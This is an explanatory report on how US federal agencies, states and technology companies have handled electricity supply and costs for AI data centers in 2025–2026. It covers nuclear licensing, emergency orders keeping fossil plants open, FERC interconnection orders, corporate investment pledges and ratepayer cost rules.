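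The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, authorized the pilot test reactors itself. Trump justified this by classifying them as research, because the NRC has authority over reactors that demonstrate commercial suitability. But in October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies use the test results in commercial license applications. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet NRC standards and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. The effectiveness of this safeguard depends on how closely NRC staff check the department's work.

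Order 14300 cut the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of outside experts, to the legal minimum. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported a November rule that concentrates the panel's reviews on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This focus is a sensible use of the experts' time if NRC staff can tell in advance which issues are significant.

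### Keeping old plants open

The administration has relied on existing plants for power in the next few years. On his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use their emergency powers to increase supply. His definition of energy included coal, oil, gas, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat, but not wind or solar power.

On April 8, 2025, Trump signed orders on coal and grid reliability. The coal order required officials to find places where coal plants could power AI data centers. The reliability order required the energy secretary to identify regions short of power and use emergency authority to keep important plants of more than 50 MW from closing.

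That authority comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary order a plant to run during a war or an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generation. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Earlier orders usually dealt with storms and heat waves. In June 2025, for example, the department let Duke Energy exceed pollution limits for about a day during extreme heat in the Carolinas.

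Wright has used the same power to stop planned retirements. In May 2025 he ordered the 1,420 MW Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its owner intended to close it. A week later he did the same for 760 MW of oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. In December he added five coal units in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, bringing the total to more than 4 GW. In theory that could supply about 14 data centers of 300 MW each. But one of the units, at Craig in Colorado, was broken when the order arrived, and its owners had to repair it.

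Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost of the orders at $80 million through September 2025, or about $600,000 a day. FERC let the company spread the cost across customers in much of the Midwest. In a study for environmental groups, the consulting firm Grid Strategies estimated that keeping open every large fossil-fuel plant due to retire by the end of 2028 would cost more than $3 billion a year.

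Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. They argued that a retirement planned years in advance, with replacement power arranged, cannot be an emergency. The administration answers that waiting for a blackout would defeat the purpose of the law. Its case is strongest in PJM, where a December 2025 auction for future generating capacity fell about 6.6 GW short of the reliability target. But a shortage expected in 2027 is a weak reason to renew an order every 90 days from 2025, because the region could use that time to build or contract for new supply.

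### The July 2025 reliability study

The department based its wider argument on a study it published in July 2025. The department projected that the average number of hours a year in which some customers lose power would rise from about 8 to more than 800 by 2030. It assumed that 104 GW of plants would close and that companies would add 209 GW, of which only 22 GW could run on demand.

Clean-energy groups and several states objected that the study's assumptions produced its result. The department counted retirements that companies had announced but might postpone, and left out most new plants that were not yet far along. It also assumed 50 GW of new data center demand, though developers would have trouble connecting that much to a grid that could not serve it. In the department's alternative scenario with no closures, the figure still rose to about 270 hours. The study therefore suggests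 that demand is growing faster than reliable supply, and that keeping old plants open would solve only part of the problem. It is much less useful for judging whether a particular plant in Michigan needs to stay open, which requires detailed regional study.

### Wind and solar

While Wright was keeping old plants open, other officials were holding back wind and solar projects. Trump froze federal approvals for wind projects on his first day in office, and in July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring its most senior officials to sign off on routine decisions about wind and solar. Trump's tax law that month ended the main tax credits for wind and solar projects that began construction after July 4, 2026, unless they were in service by the end of 2027.

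A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the freeze on wind approvals in December 2025. Later that month the Interior Department suspended five offshore wind projects under construction, citing national security, but by early February 2026 judges had allowed work on all five to resume. The projects total nearly 6 GW, more than the combined capacity of the plants Wright kept open in 2025.

The comparison slightly understates the value of coal plants, because a wind farm's output depends on the weather. In the nuclear orders, Trump cited the 2025 blackouts in Spain and Portugal to defend his preference for dispatchable plants. That argument supports building reliable plants and batteries alongside wind and solar, but it doesn't explain why a government that has declared an energy emergency would stop nearly finished wind farms.

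### Waiting for a connection

Even where a region has enough generation, a data center may wait years for a connection. A developer applies to the local utility, and engineers simulate the grid with the new load added, usually assuming peak demand and the loss of a major line or generator. If the data center would overload any equipment, someone has to upgrade that equipment first. Power plants go through a similar process with the grid operator. Each study depends on what engineers assume about other projects. Developers often apply in several places for one data center, and when they withdraw the extra applications, engineers may have to redo their studies.

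Much of the federal effort on grid connections is meant to let data centers connect without waiting for upgrades if they agree to use less grid power when demand peaks. For example, if a power line can safely carry 1,000 MW and already carries 850 MW on the hottest afternoons, a 300 MW data center would overload it by 150 MW, so the developer would have to wait for a bigger line. But if the data center agreed to halve its use of grid power on those afternoons, by switching to batteries or postponing work, it could connect to the existing line.

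In October 2025 Wright used a rarely exercised power to propose a rule to FERC, and gave the commission until April 30, 2026, to decide. Under the proposal, FERC would regulate how loads above 20 MW connect to interstate transmission lines. Customers that agreed to reduce their power use when asked, or that brought their own power plants, would get faster connection studies. State regulators objected that a data center is a retail customer, and that the Federal Power Act leaves retail service to the states. Wright argued that connecting to an interstate line is part of transmission, which FERC already regulates, and that states would keep control of retail sales.

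### FERC's orders

FERC dealt first with co-location in PJM, where technology companies wanted to put data centers beside nuclear plants. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules unfair because they didn't make clear what service such a data center could buy or on what terms. It told PJM to offer services that match how much a customer relies on the grid. A 500 MW data center with its own plant might reserve 100 MW of firm grid service and promise never to take more. It could also choose cheaper non-firm service, which PJM may interrupt, or interim service until the upgrades it needs are finished. *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* (Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FERC accepted PJM's general approach but did not fully approve any of the services. PJM had 60 days to revise them.

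At the same meeting, on June 18, FERC responded to Wright's proposal. It did not adopt a national rule. It issued six show cause orders, one for each regional grid operator under its authority, after finding provisionally that their existing rules were inadequate for large loads. Each operator had to defend its rules or propose better ones. The orders cover five subjects:

- how customers apply for service and how engineers study their requests;
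- how to stop the costs of large loads from falling on other customers;
- co-location;
- new services for customers that can reduce their demand;
- joint studies of a large load and the power plant built to serve it.

Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC thought a single rule was unlikely to suit every region. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, also described separate orders as more legally durable. FERC clearly has authority over the grid operators' transmission rules, so it could act on those without first winning a dispute with the states over who controls how retail customers connect. Gulstone and colleagues note that FERC claimed no broad new power over retail loads.

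This cautious approach takes longer and leaves coverage uneven. Companies may face different terms and definitions of a large load in each region. The orders don't cover the Southeast and much of the West, which have no regional grid operator, or most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority. The Department of Energy (2026) nonetheless welcomed them as an important step toward faster connections.

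The operators had to report by July 20 on whether they would have enough generation, and to defend or revise their rules by August 17. But they could ask FERC to pause a case for up to 90 days while they negotiated proposals with utilities and customers, which would delay their answers until November. Others would then have 30 days to respond before FERC decided. Developers were therefore unlikely to gain much from the orders in 2026.

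### New transmission lines

Better rules can increase use of the existing grid, but some regions also need new transmission lines. A line that crosses several states has usually needed approval from each, and a state that benefits little has little reason to agree. Since 2005 FERC has had limited power to approve a line when states do not, but only in corridors the Energy Department has designated, and by 2025 it had never done so.

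The 2026 permitting act widens federal authority over certain large transmission lines and limits how far states can delay them. For data centers, this may eventually matter more than the act's changes to environmental review, because it affects the electricity supply even for sites on private land. It could also help the wind and solar farms that the administration has resisted, since the best places for them are often far from the cities and data centers that would use their power. Developers still have to finance the lines, acquire land and build, so few of the lines are likely to carry power before the 2030s.

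## Company commitments: the Pittsburgh summit and the pledge to pay for power

Federal agencies can license a reactor or approve a power line, but private companies pay for most data centers and power plants. Trump has therefore sought public promises from them, first to invest and later to keep the cost of their power off other people's bills. Both kinds of promise were voluntary, though states and Congress have since turned parts of the promise on power costs into law.

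### The Pittsburgh summit

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican who used to run the hedge fund Bridgewater, hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit at Carnegie Mellon University on July 15, 2025. Trump came with the treasury, commerce, energy and interior secretaries. WHYY's *Trump promotes energy and tech investments at a summit in Pennsylvania* (2025) lists the heads of Blackstone, SoftBank, Amazon Web Services, BlackRock and ExxonMobil among the participants. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, joined a panel but left before Trump spoke.

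Trump announced "a true golden age for America" and praised "clean, beautiful coal". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dave McCormick, Donald Trump announce billions in AI and energy investments* (2025) reported that the projects on the summit's list involved gas, hydropower and nuclear plants, but no coal, oil, wind or solar. McCormick put the total at more than $90 billion for about 20 projects. The White House's *President Trump Announces $92+ Billion in AI, Energy Powerhouse Investments* (2025) gave a total of more than $92 billion. *McCormick and Trump tout $90 billion for Pa. in AI development* (Hall, 2025) gave a different cost for one project, the Limerick nuclear plant. The table shows the largest items.

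| Company or project | Amount | Purpose | Timing and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | $25 billion | Data centers and gas plants in northeastern Pennsylvania | Construction to start by the end of 2028 |
| Google | $25 billion | Data centers and AI infrastructure | Two years; covers the whole PJM region |
| FirstEnergy | $15 billion | Power lines and local grids | By the end of Trump's term |
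| Data center project in central Pennsylvania | $15 billion | Data centers | No date reported |
| CoreWeave | $6 billion | A 300 MW data center in Lancaster | In the works for about four years |
| Capital Power | About $4 billion | The Hummel gas plant | Three years; includes buying the plant |
| Brookfield | More than $3 billion | Power for Google from two dams | The dams date from the 1930s |
| Constellation | $2.4 billion (Hall: $3.4 billion) | About 15% more capacity at Limerick | No date reported |

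These amounts add up to about $95 billion, which is more than the announced total, so the organizers must have left some out or counted them differently. About $46 billion is for data centers alone, $25 billion is for Blackstone's mix of data centers and gas plants, and $15 billion is for the grid. The remaining $9 billion or so involves existing power plants.

Several of the figures measure something other than new construction in Pennsylvania. Google can spend its $25 billion anywhere from Virginia to Illinois. Brookfield's $3 billion is the value of the electricity it will sell to Google. FirstEnergy is a regulated utility, and utilities normally recover what they invest in the grid, plus a profit, from their customers. Westinghouse, which hopes to build the ten large reactors in Trump's nuclear orders, estimated $6 billion in economic activity rather than pledging to spend that amount.

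Many of the projects had also been in development for months or years. McCormick told Hall that the summit had still been a catalyst, because he had offered companies a national stage and asked them to "accelerate and finish". His account is plausible, since an appearance with the president gives companies a good reason to close a deal, but the summit probably affected when they announced their plans more than whether they would build. Blackstone's president, Jonathan Gray, said another reason for choosing Pennsylvania was that politicians of both parties wanted the investment.

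McCormick predicted tens of thousands of jobs, but most would be temporary. CoreWeave expected 600 construction jobs and 175 permanent ones in Lancaster, or about $34 million of investment per permanent job. Blackstone expected 6,000 construction jobs and 3,000 permanent ones.

### After the summit

It is too early to judge whether the three largest companies have kept their promises, because none has reached its deadline. Google has until about July 2027, Blackstone has until the end of 2028 to begin construction, and FirstEnergy has until January 2029.

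The political support that attracted Blackstone has weakened much sooner. A month before the summit, Shapiro had announced that Amazon would spend $20 billion on two data center campuses in the state. His Permit Fast Track Program, begun in November 2024, sped up state reviews of large projects, and more than half the projects it accepted were data centers. Voters then turned against data centers. On August 18, 2026, while running for reelection, Shapiro removed them from the program (Malone 2026, *Shapiro's pivot*).

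In the same executive order, Shapiro put into effect the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements. Altoona Mirror's *Shapiro order puts curbs on data center growth* (2026) says the order aims to block speculative projects and give host communities a greater say. It also tries to stop developers from shifting energy and infrastructure costs to residents, and it tells the state's environment department to apply the standards, according to The Sentinel's *Shapiro sets new rules for data centers* (2026). The order isn't a moratorium, and Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) found that a determined developer could still avoid the standards, though building without them would be much harder.

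By late October, none of the developers that had been on the fast track had signed up. Amazon and the data center company QTS signed up on December 4, according to *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements* (Jad, 2026). *Amazon and QTS sign GRID agreements for four Pennsylvania data center projects* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated news summary, reports that the companies must pay for the power and infrastructure their projects need and get at least 32% of each site's power from clean sources by 2036. The projects still need ordinary permits.

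The state can fine a company $25,000 for each day it violates an agreement. A full year of fines would total about $9 million, less than 0.05% of Amazon's planned $20 billion, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. Pennsylvania has more leverage through permits, which the companies will keep needing from the department whose agreements they signed.

### Stargate

The summit followed a much larger announcement. On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they promised to invest $500 billion in AI data centers over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, through a venture called Stargate. Elon Musk said at once that they didn't have the money. As in Pennsylvania, some of the work had begun before the event. Builders broke ground at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024, and part of it was running by September 2025.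 OpenAI said that month that its planned sites came to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years. The partners have therefore had enough money to build some working data centers, but OpenAI's totals covered planned capacity and spending, and the partners have until January 2029 to spend the full $500 billion.

### What the companies pledged to pay for

By early 2026 the administration also had to answer voters who feared that they would pay for this construction through their electricity bills. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* and a summary by the American Public Power Association, the seven companies promised to:

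- build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" power generation to meet their data centers' needs;
- pay for all the grid upgrades those data centers require;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment set aside for them even if they don't use it;
- make backup generators available to the grid in a shortage, where possible;
- hire and train local workers.

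The promise to pay for unused power matters because if a utility builds a plant for a data center that then closes or never opens, somebody must still pay for the plant.

On July 23, Trump expanded the pledge. The White House counted 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. NextEra Energy, Duke Energy and Southern Company joined, as did the developers Equinix and Digital Realty. The utilities' signatures matter because technology companies have to negotiate their electricity rates with utilities.

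### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A new data center can raise or lower what other customers pay for the grid. Suppose a region's customers have a combined peak demand of 2,700 MW and pay $270 million a year for their grid, or $100,000 per MW. A 300 MW data center arrives, and the utility spreads all grid costs evenly over the new total of 3,000 MW. If the upgrades for the data center cost $15 million a year, the charge falls to $95,000 per MW and the other customers save 5%, because the data center helps pay for the existing grid. If the upgrades cost $60 million a year, the charge rises to $110,000 per MW and the other customers pay 10% more. According to a memo on the website of the developer CloudHQ, large users can spread fixed costs, but this may not work when serving them requires expensive new plants or lines.

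A company that keeps the pledge would pay the $60 million itself, and the other customers would be no worse off. But it can be hard to decide which upgrades a data center caused. The cause is clear for a substation at the data center's gate, but a high-voltage line two states away may also serve a growing suburb and a new wind farm, as Paullin (2026) explained in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, an article about Google's deal with an Indiana utility. According to Howland (2026) in *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*, Maryland's ratepayer advocate complained to FERC that PJM makes customers pay for lines that data centers need but that don't benefit those customers.

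Scarce generating capacity is the bigger problem in PJM. The grid operator holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and every plant it accepts receives the same price. Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW at $30,000 per MW, for a total of $3 billion a year. Data centers add 3,000 MW, no one builds new plants in time, and the price doubles to $60,000. The data centers pay $180 million for all the capacity they use, but everyone else's bill still doubles to $6 billion.

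PJM's prices have risen far more than that. The auction price went from about $29 per MW per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333 for the year beginning in June 2027, and it would have gone higher without a cap. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half the cost of three recent auctions to data centers. Plant retirements and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

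### Will bills fall?

At the July event Trump promised that "electricity bills for American families will actually come down" because technology companies would have plenty of power left over and put it into the grid. This could work, because if companies built more capacity than they used, the effect in the auction example would be reversed and everyone would pay a lower price. There is also some historical support. Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster.

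But those years mostly came before the shortage, and producing a surplus requires power plants that haven't been built. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted that the waiting list for gas turbines is years long. Average US household electricity prices rose about 5% in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration, faster than general inflation. The consulting firm ICF estimated that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, which would bring a $150 bill to between $172.50 and $210.

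ICF's estimate covers growth in demand from all sources, not just data centers, and bills also rise for other reasons, such as storm damage and aging equipment. But for Trump to be right about this decade, companies would have to build enough to offset all of these increases. It is more realistic to hope that the pledge will make bills rise less than they otherwise would.

Trump's restrictions on wind and solar power work against even this. In a partisan estimate from July 2026, Democratic staff projected that continued limits on renewable energy would add $85 a year to the average household's bills, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Releases Fact Sheet Outlining How Trump’s Attacks on Renewable Energy Projects* (2026).

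### Can anyone enforce the pledge?

The pledge is nonbinding, and critics doubt that companies will honor it when it becomes expensive. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies that had signed the pledge were opposing state legislation "to force them to deliver on their promises". A company that intends to pay its share loses little from a well-written law and would gain some assurance that its competitors must pay too, though it could still object to the details of a particular bill.

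In the best reply to the critics, Jeff Jakubiak, an energy lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, told Semafor he expected the pledge to result in more power generation than companies would otherwise have built. Technology companies want to stay on good terms with the administration, and breaking a promise made at the White House could damage that relationship. This gives them a motive to build something, but it doesn't settle how much each company owes for a shared power line.

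State regulators can settle that through tariffs, which are the approved terms on which a utility sells power. Martucci (2026) reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the number of tariffs for large loads had increased sharply since early 2025. An upfront payment protects other customers if a project fails before it opens, and an exit fee protects them if it closes early. About a third of the data center energy laws that states have recently enacted contain protections for ratepayers, according to the lobbying firm MultiState. These protections apply to sites above 10 MW in South Dakota but only above 150 MW in Alabama, so a developer can still choose the state with the easiest terms.

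### The PJM principles

States cannot fix a regional capacity market by themselves. In January 2026 the administration and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed on a statement of principles for PJM's market. They urged PJM to extend the price cap in its regular auctions and to hold a special auction in which technology companies would sign 15-year contracts to pay for new power plants. Data centers that had neither brought their own power nor agreed to cut their use in a shortage would pay for the new plants. The White House predicted the largest program of power plant construction in US history.

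By July, the White House was complaining that PJM had failed to implement the statement and warning it to do so "before it is too late". Neither the president nor the governors can order PJM to comply. PJM proposes its own rules after long negotiations with its members, including power plant owners and the utilities that buy from them. FERC then decides whether to approve the rules.

The administration has since tried to use that process. In October the Energy Department argued in a rare filing at FERC that PJM should be able to track whether each large project opens, shrinks or disappears, so that the customers responsible for new power plants pay for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Consumer advocates from five states said that FERC's own June order to PJM on large loads failed to address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland,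 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

### What the 2026 permitting act makes binding

Congress took up the pledge's central promise in the summer of 2026. In July, a House committee approved a bill that covered power plants as well as the grid but left state commissions to consider how to apply it, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. In September, Senator Martin Heinrich blocked a House-passed bill because he thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy* (2026). Two weeks later, he and three colleagues introduced the permitting act, which has its own cost rules.

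The act covers large computing sites connected to the main power grid, including AI data centers and bitcoin mines. According to *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (Ward, 2026), their owners must pay the full cost of the electric service and infrastructure that utilities provide for them, and utilities may not recover those costs from anyone else. A data center that accepts interruptible grid service can pay less for transmission. States keep their authority over retail service.

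Utilities must also obtain a financial guarantee or other funding before building anything for such a site. An owner that cancels its contract may still owe the costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). This turns the pledge's promise to pay for unused equipment into a legal duty. Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) describes the requirement as one for new AI data centers, so it gives customers no reason to expect refunds for what existing ones have already cost them.

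Much depends on rules that FERC has yet to write. It must propose them by early March 2027 and then has up to another year to finish them, so they may not be final until 2028. FERC will have to decide how to measure the added cost of a shared line, the question that has divided PJM's customers.

Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimated that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the act, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, says the estimate covers ten years. The extra $3.5 billion a year would save each US household about $27 annually if all of it went to households, but in practice they would save less because businesses would share it.

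King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, modeled the act as introduced and projected that household bills would be $50 to $78 a year lower in 2040 than without it. The savings would come partly from the cost rules and partly from new transmission lines connecting cheaper power plants. Because these savings are relative to a forecast, bills could still be higher in 2040 than they are now. Two academics, Cha and Kircher (2026), told congressional staff in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* that the act would speed up data center construction with little or no benefit to affordability.

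The act is strongest where a utility can trace a cost to a particular customer. For example, it bars utilities from passing on the cost of a generator built for a data center. It will be harder to apply to the doubled auction price in the example above, because the extra money goes to plants that were already running and no utility built anything for the data center. Households in PJM would get relief from that higher price only if new supply arrived faster than new demand.
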